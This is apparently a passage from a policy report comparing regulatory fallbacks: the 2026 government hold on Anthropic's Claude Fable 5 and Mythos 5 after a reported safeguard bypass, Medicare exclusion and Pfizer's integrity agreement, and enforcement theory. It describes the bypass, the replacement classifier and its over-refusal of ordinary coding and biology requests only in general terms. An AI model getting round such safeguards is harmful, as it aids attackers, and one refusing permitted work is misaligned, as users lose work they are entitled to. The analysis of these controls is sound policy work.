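Anthropic's customers had no notice of the suspension. Some companies had built Fable 5 into their own software, and others had systems that automatically adopt the newest model, so they could have depended on it without deciding to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace every internal tool, sales platform and customer service that might call either model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Fable 5 through their cloud platforms, got it back slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers.

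The most specific claim of harm came from Legion. In its complaint, Legion described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and said each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Legion was asking a court to overturn the order, so it had reason to describe the damage in strong terms. It had also had access to the model for only three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available. A hold on a model that customers had used for a year would probably do much more damage. No estimate of the total cost to customers appears to exist.

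Nearly 150 security specialists objected on different grounds in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media, in *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

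These are informed opinions from people who use or sell security tools, and nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unfixed because of the order. The argument is also stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because the Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software, while Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to refuse much security work.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. Its letter of 26 June exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and about 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic was still working with officials on access for foreign partners when the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

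### The safeguards that replaced the hold

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure does not cover unreported techniques.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

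Passing requests to an older model is less disruptive for users than refusing them, but it protects only against abilities the older model lacks. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the same attack code. If those tests were right, the new classifier sends suspicious requests to a model that can also fulfil them, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. That may be reasonable, since Opus 4.8 was already on the market, but it also means the fix did little about the behaviour that prompted the order.

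Anthropic gave the government other commitments besides a filter. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, with help from its own staff, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside computing power for government research.

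These terms go well beyond the fault in Fable 5 because they cover models that Anthropic had not yet built. A company with its main product switched off is in a weak position to refuse them.

Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release. The US government still learned of Amazon's technique within three days of the launch. More testing before release should catch more problems, but a regulator would still need a way to respond to those that appear later.

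### Comparing the two fallbacks

| | Deployment hold | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | hours | about two weeks |
| Who bears the cost | every user of both models | users whose harmless requests trigger the filter |
| Protection | stops all misuse of these two models by outside users | blocks the reported technique and close variants |
| Main gap | attackers can use other models | attackers can find new techniques |

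A hold makes sense as a temporary measure when a bypass is serious, because it works immediately and also protects against undiscovered techniques. The developer can build a narrower protection while the model is unavailable. The June episode roughly followed this sequence, although neither side described it that way.

Whether the 18-day suspension was worthwhile depends on the disputed comparison between models. If Haiku 4.5 could do everything the bypass unlocked, the suspension cut off every customer for almost no protection. If the bypass would have worked on harder targets, the suspension closed a real gap. The public evidence so far favours Anthropic, though most of it came from Anthropic. The case for suspending Mythos 5 looks weaker still, because Amazon's technique bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had deliberately given vetted Mythos 5 users a version with fewer safeguards.

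### Notice, a narrower order, or an older model

A notice period would have helped customers but left the suspected danger in place. Anthropic took about two weeks to review the report and prepare the new classifier, so notice long enough to avoid the hold would have left the bypass open for that time. Public notice would also have told attackers that a bypass existed. A private warning of a day or two would have been a better compromise, since Anthropic could have prepared customers to switch models.

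The same bureau allowed more time when it restricted remote access to advanced chips in November. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition period. Officials may reasonably act faster against a possible cyberattack than against rented computing power, but the chip rule shows that the bureau can include a transition period in an export control.

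Lutnick could have issued a narrower order that restricted only users in countries such as China and Russia, which his legal authority named. Anthropic could have blocked those locations far more easily than it could check nationality, although determined users would have disguised where they were. He could also have let vetted American users keep Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the start, instead of both exemptions coming two weeks later. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring those employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

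Another possibility was for Anthropic to block all security work on Fable 5 while lawyers and scientists kept access. This would have been hard to enforce because Amazon's technique apparently resembled an ordinary request to repair code. A reliable block might have had to cover much of the programming that customers were paying for.

Switching every user to Opus 4.8 would have kept most services running. Anthropic already had a way to do this, since Fable 5 launched with a system that sent high-risk requests to that model. But software tuned to one model may behave differently with another, and Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to check a substitute against their testing procedures, promises to customers and industry rules. A regulator could ask developers to name a substitute model before each release, so that customers could test their software with it before any switch.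 Switching to Opus 4.8 would have taken little work in June and might have been the best of the alternatives, provided that the older model did not share the dangerous ability.

### Models that anyone can download

The hold worked because Anthropic ran both models on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies or added the new classifier to them.

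Export law might not have helped either. Harvard Law Review notes that export rules exempt software that is already widely available. A developer could therefore put a model beyond this kind of order by publishing it, though it would give up most of its control over who profits from the model. The members of Congress asked the department whether unrestricted models with public weights had the same abilities as Fable 5. The question is pressing because Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples in Anthropic's tests, and its Chinese developer is known for publishing its models' weights.

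Any hold on such models has to come before release. Afterwards, a regulator can only warn users, help potential victims fix their software, or try to restrict the companies that host copies.

### What the government did next

The order soon affected another developer, OpenAI. In late June the White House asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the normal process, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. Because the limit applied before release, customers did not lose a model they already used.

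It also followed a route that President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called voluntary, under which developers can give officials up to 30 days' access before launch. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow that route. He expected the government to write more rules on releases.

As of early December, there appeared to be no rule on when the government may suspend an AI model. The bureau's November rule covers remote access to chips, not to models. It also formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights, which the administration had already said it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To restrict another model, the department would probably have to send another letter or create a new category of controlled technology. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a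 temporary category with technical thresholds, so that developers could see which abilities would make a model subject to controls.

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. Besides the outside auditors due by the end of 2026, it provides for an independent committee to review compliance, and the companies want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has vowed to use a range of executive powers, including export controls, against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

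## Exclusion from Medicare, a sanction often too severe to use

*Exclusion* bars a company or person for years from Medicare, Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes) and other federal health programmes. Those programmes then pay for nothing the company supplies. By comparison, the Commerce Department's order kept Claude Fable 5 from its customers for 18 days. US health officials seldom exclude large companies. A large drug maker would lose much of its American business, and patients on Medicare would have to pay for its medicines themselves or go without.

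The government must exclude anyone convicted of health-care fraud, patient abuse or certain drug offences, according to Arnold & Porter's *The War on Fraud Reaches the States* (2026). The exclusion lasts at least five years and has no upper limit, as LeadingAge's *Secretary Kennedy Extends Exclusion Authority to CMS* explains. The law also lists 17 grounds on which officials may choose to exclude a company, including submitting false claims for payment.

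Officials must therefore exclude a company after a conviction. Most fraud cases, however, end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing, and officials can then choose a milder response. Under the mandatory rule, prosecutors in practice make the decision, because they choose whom to charge and with what, and can avoid seeking a conviction if they fear its consequences. By contrast, a trading desk with poor test scores must return to the bank formula, whatever officials would prefer.

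### The subsidiary that pleaded guilty for Pfizer

In September 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion for illegally promoting its medicines. The Justice Department called it the largest health-care fraud settlement in its history. The criminal case concerned Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug the company had marketed for uses the FDA had not approved. The civil case covered Bextra and three other drugs, and included claims that Pfizer had paid health-care providers to prescribe them (Healio 2009).

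| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine, then the largest in US history | $1.195 billion |
| Further criminal payment by the subsidiary Pharmacia & Upjohn | $105 million |
| Civil settlement, federal share | about $669 million |
| Civil settlement, states' Medicaid share | about $331 million |

The guilty plea came from Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., a subsidiary four levels below Pfizer, and not from Pfizer itself, according to Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary*. Griffin and Segal (2010) reported for CNN in *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail* that the government excluded this subsidiary from Medicare, although it had never sold a pill. Pfizer could continue selling to the federal programmes.

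The subsidiary had been used this way before. Pfizer's *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ* announced that a company of the same name would plead guilty to offering an improper payment to an outside vendor. That case concerned events at Pharmacia before Pfizer bought it in 2003. Techdirt reports that the subsidiary was created the day Pfizer and federal officials agreed on its guilty plea, probably meaning the plea in this earlier case. By 2009, Pfizer had a company that could plead guilty again without reducing Pfizer's sales.

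Prosecutors told Griffin and Segal that excluding Pfizer would most likely have caused its collapse. They expected Medicare and Medicaid patients to lose access to its products, employees who had no part in the fraud to lose their jobs, and shareholders to suffer heavy losses. The harm to patients is the strongest reason against exclusion. Shareholders lose money from any large fine, so their losses are a poor reason to avoid exclusion in particular.

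Techdirt objected that other companies would have taken over Pfizer's products if it had closed. That may be true over several years, but patients would have needed their medicines in the meantime. Nobody could test the prediction that Pfizer would collapse, and Pfizer had a strong incentive to encourage it.

The prosecutors' difficulty arose partly because exclusion applied to a whole legal entity. New Zealand's central bank could withdraw one of ANZ's models, and the FDA could freeze new approvals that relied on one Ranbaxy factory. Prosecutors could narrow an exclusion only by finding an entity that would lose nothing by being excluded.

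### The agreement that companies sign instead

Pfizer also signed a five-year *corporate integrity agreement*, with annual reviews of its compliance programme, according to FDAnews' *Pfizer to Pay $2.3 Billion, Undergo Annual Reviews for Off-Label Promotion* (2009). Pfizer signed it with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who investigates fraud in the federal health programmes and decides on most exclusions. Under such an agreement, the inspector general gives up the right to exclude a company over its past conduct, and the company accepts supervision in return.

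The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these agreements in *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018). Agreements with larger companies run for five years, and those with small practices now run for three. All 32 agreements in GAO's sample required the company to hire an *independent review organisation*, an outside firm that might check whether the company's bills to Medicare were justified. Most also required a compliance officer. The two drug makers in the sample had 30 days to pass on any letter from the FDA about improper promotion of their products.

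Companies must report to the inspector general every year, and the penalties for failing to do so are fixed in advance. A late report costs a larger company $2,500 a day, or about $912,500 for a full year. A false certification costs $50,000, up from $5,000 before about 2012. These amounts are the same for every company of that type, so they are small for one that has just paid $2.3 billion.

The stronger threat is exclusion for repeated or flagrant breaches, but it is hard to believe if the company signed the agreement because officials thought exclusion would do too much damage.

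Supervision is also fairly light. A staff attorney or analyst monitors each agreement, and officials made an average of 18 site visits a year, each lasting a day or a day and a half. The company chooses its own reviewer, although the inspector general can sometimes demand a different one. The Ranbaxy court order went further by giving the FDA the power to approve the audit plan and letting the auditor meet officials without the company present.

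### The 2016 criteria

The inspector general's new guidance on when to use the discretionary power, HHS-OIG's *Criteria for implementing section 1128(b)(7) exclusion authority* (April 2016), starts from a presumption in favour of exclusion, which a company can rebut. Officials consider the nature of the misconduct and the company's behaviour during the investigation, efforts to improve and compliance history. None of these factors has a set weight, so officials could exclude a company solely because it had badly harmed patients.

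The criteria also rank the possible responses by the risk a company poses. HHS-OIG's *Fraud Risk and Heightened Scrutiny* counts how often officials used each response when settling fraud cases.

| Response, from highest risk to lowest | Typical case | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, first three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | the most serious risk | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Heightened scrutiny | the company refuses an agreement | 1 | 2 | 2 |
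| Integrity agreement | the company accepts supervision | 37 | 29 | 18 |
| No further action | lower risk, with the power to exclude held in reserve | 193 | 184 | 168 |
| Release | the company reported the fraud itself and cooperated | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The inspector general labels the 2023 counts as covering a single quarter, but their size suggests they cover a full year. Across the three columns, officials excluded 40 of 697 parties, about 6%, and took no further action against 78%. That seems far from a presumption of exclusion, though many of these cases were small. Since 2014 the inspector general has generally sought an agreement only where losses to the programmes exceed $500,000 for a small business or $1 million for a larger one, unless patients are at risk.

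Under the 2016 criteria, a company that reports itself in good faith can avoid both exclusion and supervision. This gives companies a stronger reason to come forward than ANZ had, or than companies have under the FDA's policy on false data.

*Heightened scrutiny* applies to companies that officials think need an agreement but that refuse to sign one. The inspector general publishes their names and may audit them or ask Medicare to review their bills. The hospital group UCHealth joined the list in 2024 after settling a $23 million case over emergency department billing, according to Mintz's *Additional Health Care Provider Joins the OIG's "Heightened Scrutiny" List in 2024* (2025). UCHealth admitted no wrongdoing. HHS-OIG's *OIG Corporate Integrity Agreements* showed 14 names on the list as of 3 December 2026.

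Companies refuse to sign partly because of the cost of outside reviewers and compliance systems, and some see the list as an attempt to shame them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Dental Practice and Related Management Company Settle Medicaid Fraud Claims*. The inspector general classes companies that refuse as high risk and those that sign as medium risk, but both stay in the programmes. A company can therefore refuse the agreement without being excluded.

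Most companies still sign. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review 2025* reports 15 new agreements and three refusals in 2025. Signing benefits a company because the inspector general gives up the power to exclude it over the settled conduct, but keeps that power if the company refuses.

### Who does get excluded

Officials often exclude individuals. In the six months to 31 March 2026 they excluded 1,183 people and 29 companies or other organisations, according to ProviderTrust's *OIG Spring 2026 Semiannual Report*.

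Large companies nearly always get an agreement instead. Between July 2005 and July 2017 the inspector general signed 652 agreements, including 37 with drug makers, which accounted for $11.8 billion of the $19.2 billion in related settlements. Over the same period the inspector general excluded only four parties for breaking their agreements, none of them a drug maker. GAO also counted 65 exclusions linked to Justice Department settlements from late 2010 onwards, but did not break them down by size. No major drug maker's parent company appears ever to have been excluded.

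One of the four was a national chain of dental clinics that mainly treated children on Medicaid. Officials sent it five warnings between March 2012 and January 2014 for failures that included not reporting serious problems with patient care. In September 2014 they excluded it for five years. The chain's patients depended on it too, so dependence alone does not protect a company from exclusion. Officials may have thought that children could find another dentist more easily than patients could replace a patented drug.

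Fines for breaking agreements were also rare. The inspector general demanded penalties 41 times in those 12 years, with a median of $18,000, and collected about $5.4 million in total. That is about 0.03% of what the companies under agreement had paid in settlements.

Repeat offending, as measured by repeat agreements, was more common among drug makers than overall. Fifteen organisations signed more than one agreement in the period, according to GAO's *HHS Office of Inspector General's Agreements to Protect Federal Health Care Program Integrity*. The pharmacy company CVS Caremark signed four, while Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi-Aventis each signed two. These three drug makers account for six of the industry's 37 agreements, or 16%, whereas repeat signers account for 5% of agreements overall. The inspector general also extended five agreements after new settlements, including Novartis's, which it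 extended by five years.

These figures don't prove that the agreements failed. The inspector general says repeat signers were generally large corporations whose agreements covered different parts of the business. A new settlement may also concern conduct from before the previous agreement. Without a comparison group of similar companies that paid fines but signed no agreement, nobody can say how much fraud the agreements prevented.

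In July 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. gave the exclusion power to the agency that runs Medicare, which now shares it with the inspector general. McDermott's *CMS enforcement arsenal expands to share OIG's exclusion authority* (2026) noted in August that the agency had published no criteria for using it. The inspector general published answers to questions about the arrangement in October. The agency may exclude more small providers, but it also has to keep patients supplied with medicines, so it has at least as much reason as the inspector general to spare a large drug maker.

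### Was the substitute just a cost of business?

Critics made this objection within days of the Pfizer settlement. *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*, by POGO, a group that tracks misconduct by federal contractors, called such penalties another cost of doing business. A commentary in Business Standard said that none of Pfizer's earlier penalties had hurt it enough to change its behaviour. If a company earns more from illegal marketing than it expects to pay in fines, and knows that officials will not exclude it, breaking the law can make commercial sense. The small penalties for breaching an agreement do little to change this.

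The defence of these agreements is that exclusion was never a realistic alternative. Prosecutors were unwilling to seek a conviction of Pfizer's parent company, so without an agreement it would have paid the $2.3 billion and faced no supervision afterwards. Supervision under the agreements does sometimes uncover misconduct. A hospice company received the largest penalty GAO found, more than $3 million, after the required reviews and official site visits showed that it had not corrected its billing.

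The defence is convincing for 2009, when officials had to work with the powers they had, but less so as a reason to leave the system unchanged. Penalties that rose with a company's revenue, or a ban limited to the product it had marketed illegally, would have given officials options between a $2,500 daily fine and the possible collapse of a company.

### How far an AI developer resembles Pfizer

Business Standard compared Pfizer with AIG, an insurer that the US government rescued in the 2008 financial crisis because its failure would have damaged so many others. Officials might reason the same way about a dominant AI developer if hospitals, banks and government departments depended on its models.

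The case for sparing an AI developer would usually be weaker than the case for sparing Pfizer. A patent can leave patients with only one source of a drug, whereas several AI companies sell models with similar abilities. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 still had Opus 4.8. The two cases would be more alike if one developer moved well ahead of its rivals, or if customers could not move their software to another model.

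The government also buys from the companies it regulates. Medicare needs Pfizer's drugs, and the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. A department that relies on a model has a reason to argue against any sanction that would take it away. Exclusion is so severe for drug makers because federal programmes are such large buyers, but an AI developer with many private customers could survive a federal purchasing ban, as Anthropic did when it kept releasing models after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Officials might therefore use such a ban more readily, although it would leave a dangerous model on sale to everyone else.

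An AI regulator could copy the integrity agreement more easily than exclusion. It could require regular reports, executives' signatures on safety claims and an outside reviewer. Qualified reviewers would be hard to find. GAO found 173 organisations doing this work for health companies, including large accounting firms such as Ernst & Young and PwC. Much of that work is checking bills, and far fewer organisations can test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

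The daily penalties would also need to be larger. The EU's daily penalties, which can reach 5% of average daily turnover, would be much harder for a large developer to ignore than $2,500 a day.

An AI law would also have to close the gap that Pfizer's subsidiary used. If a fallback applied only to the legal entity that broke the rules, a developer could let a subsidiary with no models take the blame. Applying the fallback to the model and to any company that controls it would prevent this.

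## How the cases compare

Only the banks and Boeing had formal permission to assess themselves. For the other cases, the table lists the closest equivalent to a fallback.

| Case | What replaces self-assessment | Size of the jump | Products already in use | Time allowed | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading desks | the standard formula | up to about sixfold for one desk on 2016 figures | the formula covers existing trades at once | none | a green test result and 12 months within the loss limits |
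| ANZ's operational-risk model | the standard formula | 57% for that risk, about 2% of the bank's capital | covered at once | none | none announced |
| AI company frameworks | the next tier of safeguards, or a halt at the top | modest at Anthropic's ASL-3, very large at OpenAI's Critical | safeguards apply mainly from release | set by the company | the company shows that the model is below the threshold |
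| Boeing | FAA staff issue the certificates | same standard, different inspectors | stay in service | about a year in practice for the MAX | no measurable criteria at first; over six years for the MAX |
| Drug makers | an outside audit and a freeze on new approvals | no approvals that rely on the doubtful data | usually stay on sale | none | audit, repair plan and inspection; 18 months to over 17 years |
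| EU and state AI laws | an outside certifier, or an official's order | varies by product | certificates can outlive their certifier by nine months | set by law or by the official | a new certificate or a corrected product |
| Claude Fable 5 | a deployment hold, then a new filter | complete loss of access | stopped within hours | none | negotiated in 18 days |
| Medicare exclusion | no federal payment, or more often an agreement | possible collapse for a large drug maker | programmes stop paying | five warnings over 22 months for one dental chain | at least five years after a conviction |

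Officials mostly chose narrow fallbacks, which require separating the part that failed from the rest. Each trading desk has its own profits and losses, so a supervisor can see which desk's model went wrong. An AI developer may use the same testing tools and staff for all its models, so a regulator would first have to trace which assessments a fault had affected.

Except for trading desks, the vaguest part of the rules was usually how a company could regain permission. A company that cannot tell how to do so has less reason to spend money on fixing its problems and more reason to lobby.

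### Products already in use

The cases differ most in how they treat products that customers already have. A bank must meet the new capital requirement at once, the FAA and the FDA left aircraft and medicines in use, EU certificates can stay valid for nine months, and the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 within hours.

For an AI model, the choice should depend on whether the doubt concerns that particular model, whether the developer can switch it off, and what its users would turn to instead.

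A regulator can lose trust in an assessment without any reason to suspect the model. If an auditor loses its licence because of a conflict of interest involving another client, the model is probably as safe as it was the day before, so the EU's approach fits. The old assessment can stay valid for some months while someone repeats it. But if the developer misreported that model's own test results, there is no sound assessment to extend. The FDA faced this problem with Ranbaxy's approved drugs. An AI regulator in the same position should retest the model quickly and require extra safeguards in the meantime.

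A hold works only on a model that runs on servers the developer controls. If the weights are published, a regulator can really influence only the developer's next release. A regulator should also check that a developer can carry out a partial restriction before ordering one, since Anthropic could not block foreigners without blocking other users.

The benefit and harm of a hold both depend on what substitutes people have. Customers lose less if they can switch to an older model, but attackers can switch too. A hold does the most good when the model has a dangerous ability that no other product offers and its customers could manage with something weaker, and the least when hospitals depend on the model and anyone can download an equally dangerous one. A hold could increase the danger if users moved to a published model without filters.

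### A model of the regulator's choice

The cost of a fallback also affects whether officials will use it at all. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unsafe and *H* the harm it would do if it were unsafe and nobody acted. Let *C* be the cost of the fallback, including the cost to customers, and *e* the share of the harm that the fallback prevents. A regulator that wants the lowest expected loss should act if

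*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Suppose *H* is 100. A deployment hold costs 30 and prevents all the harm, so it is worth ordering only if *p* is above 0.30. Added safeguards cost 6 and prevent 60% of the harm, so they are better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.10.

Each fallback's expected loss is the loss it causes directly plus the harm it is expected to leave. Safeguards leave 40 units of harm if the model is unsafe, which has probability *p*, so their expected loss is 6 + 40*p*. The hold's expected loss is always 30, so the hold is better when *p* is above 0.60.

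| Probability that the model is unsafe | Loss if the regulator does nothing | Loss with safeguards | Loss with a hold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 8 | 30 | do nothing |
| 0.20 | 20 | 14 | 30 | safeguards |
| 0.40 | 40 | 22 | 30 | safeguards |
| 0.70 | 70 | 34 | 30 | hold |

At 0.20, a regulator that can only order a hold does nothing, which is sensible because its expected loss is 20 and a hold would bring a loss of 30. If it could also require safeguards, it would do so and expect a loss of 14.

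The drawback of the milder option is that, between 0.30 and 0.60, a regulator with both powers chooses safeguards, whereas one with only the hold would have stopped the model. At 0.40, choosing safeguards saves 24 in costs but leaves 16 in expected harm. People who think officials underestimate the dangers of AI could reasonably object to giving them the milder option.

Larger harms favour the hold. If *H* is 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the hold beats safeguards once *p* is above 0.06. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) similarly argue that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to its most severe measures. The hold is worth less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If it prevented only half of the original 100 units of harm, it would beat doing nothing only when *p* was above 0.60.

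An outside assessment doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it gives the regulator more information about *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.20 and a perfect test could immediately show whether the model was unsafe. One time in five, it would be unsafe, and the regulator would order a hold, with a loss of 30. Otherwise the regulator would do nothing and lose nothing. The expected loss is 0.20 × 30, or 6, compared with 14 for safeguards alone, so the test is worth up to 8. Real tests are worth less because they take time and can be wrong. A test that is always inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology trials were, is worth nothing for this decision.

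### Where the cases fit the model

Several cases match the prediction that highly disruptive fallbacks go unused. New Zealand's central bank withdrew the model that ANZ could easily do without and left in place the ones whose loss would have cost the bank more. US health officials excluded a dental chain from federal health programs but not Pfizer. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before the pledge ever applied.

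The Fable 5 order does not match. Officials imposed a complete hold based on disputed evidence. They may have thought the possible harm was enormous, but they may also have given little weight to the cost, which fell on Anthropic and its customers when the government was already in conflict with the company. An official who treats *C* as close to zero will order a hold even when the evidence is slight.

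A regulator whose only fallback is harsh may therefore be too slow to use it against a company it depends on and too quick to use it against one it dislikes. Milder powers help with the first problem, while the second calls for a published standard and a duty to give reasons.

### Evidence from courts and laboratories

Economists have studied a similar problem in criminal law. Older models treated the size of a fine and the chance of punishment as separate choices, which implied that a government could check rarely and impose the maximum fine on everyone it caught. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) argued that the two are linked when a court must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. As the fine rises, the chance of conviction falls, so maximum fines for every offence could encourage crime. He concluded that fines should rise with the seriousness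 of the offence.

English court records support the link. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied trials at London's Old Bailey from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different crimes at different times, which let the researchers compare the change in verdicts for the affected crimes with the change for others. The chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points after abolition, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). It also rose by about five points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, and both effects lasted.

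Uncertainty about guilt seems to make people hesitate to impose larger fines. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015), one participant could take money meant for charity. In some rounds the money could also disappear by chance. A second participant saw only that it was gone and decided whether to fine the first. A higher fine made punishment significantly less frequent only when chance could have been responsible. The higher fine still discouraged taking the money, but less than it would have if people had punished just as often.

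The evidence is mixed, though. Feess and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Baumann and Friehe in which the size of the sanction did not affect how often people punished.

Jurors and laboratory subjects choose between punishing and not punishing, and they mostly worry about punishing an innocent person. A regulator may think differently, because a hold harms customers even if the model is unsafe. Suppose the regulator in the example ignored that harm and counted the 30 only when the model was safe. It would order a hold if 100*p* exceeded 30 × (1 − *p*), so its threshold would fall from 0.30 to about 0.23, and it would still do nothing at 0.20.

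Enforcement can also fall because penalties deter violations. In 1974 Congress made price-fixing a felony, and the government later brought fewer major criminal cases. *New Insights into the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Snyder, 1989) found that felony penalties led more defendants to plead not guilty and made convictions harder to win, but it also argued that the tougher penalties had deterred companies from fixing prices. Either explanation could account for the lack of additions since 2011 to the FDA's list of companies with untrustworthy data.

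### Graduated sanctions and their critics

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes the same problem in agencies whose only effective power is to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that officials can justify it only for extraordinary offences. Companies therefore do not believe the threat, and even a very strict law can do little to regulate them.

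Their answer was an *enforcement pyramid*. An agency starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent revocation. It climbs when the company resists and comes down when the company cooperates. Escalation also removes the advantage of delay, since a company that bargains for time faces rising penalties.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the severe sanction as the final step, arguing that the harsher it is, the more companies will cooperate at the early steps. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. This group included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks, and a broadcasting tribunal that could revoke licences. The study called such agencies "benign big guns", but acknowledged that the data were not adequate to show how well the agencies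 achieved their goals.

Their theory makes unused sanctions hard to interpret, because officials may never need to exclude a drug maker if the threat of exclusion works. But several drug makers had to sign a second integrity agreement, which is some evidence that the threat was weak.

Baldwin and Black list reasons why an agency may stay at the bottom of the pyramid whatever the company does. It may lack the powers or evidence for the next step, or fear the political consequences and the reaction from business. Moving back down the pyramid can also be hard, because punishment damages the trust that persuasion depends on. They also report Karen Yeung's objection that the pyramid ties the response to a company's cooperation more than to the seriousness of the breach. A cooperative developer with a very dangerous model would then get a milder response than an obstructive developer with a minor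 fault.

Nobody has shown that the pyramid works better than the alternatives. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a post on the regulatory research blog Regulatory Frontlines, describes a review that narrowed more than 1,000 articles citing the book to 30. The reviewer concluded in the blog's *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) that it was still unknown whether the approach outperforms others on average, or when it works best.

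Proposals for AI have similar gaps. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve denial of market access for especially serious breaches. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. One unreliable assessment would fall far short of that. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company's governance can reduce risk but not eliminate it, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Both points suggest that AI regulators would need a measure they could use before a disaster or a long record of defiance.

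### The case against a mild fallback

A fallback can also be so mild that developers don't mind it. In the example, safeguards cost a fifth as much as a hold. If the developer bore all the costs, officials would have to require safeguards five times as often to create the same threat.

Letting a regulator require safeguards, as well as impose a hold, strengthens the threat to the developer when evidence is weak, as it mostly has been with AI models, and weakens it when evidence is strong. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.30. A regulator that can only impose a hold never acts, so the developer expects to lose nothing. A regulator that can also require safeguards does so in two thirds of cases, and the developer expects to lose 4. If *p* is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the developer expects to lose 21 under the hold alone but only 15 under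 the combination.

Some of the cases support the objection. Health companies can refuse an integrity agreement and stay in Medicare, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and accepted closer regulatory attention instead. But a fallback can be expensive even when it leaves a company in business, as Westpac New Zealand's temporary capital add-on was. Regulators can adjust the size of such a requirement without changing the kind of fallback.

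A strict fallback does not guarantee that companies will value permission to assess their own risks. Some banks, for example, chose the standard formula from the start.

### Do automatic triggers solve the problem?

An automatic rule doesn't depend on an official having the courage to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to an army burning the bridges behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat. Baldwin and Black give the example of *prompt corrective action* in US banking, where the law specifies what the deposit insurer should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. The Basel rule for trading desks in the red zone works the same way.

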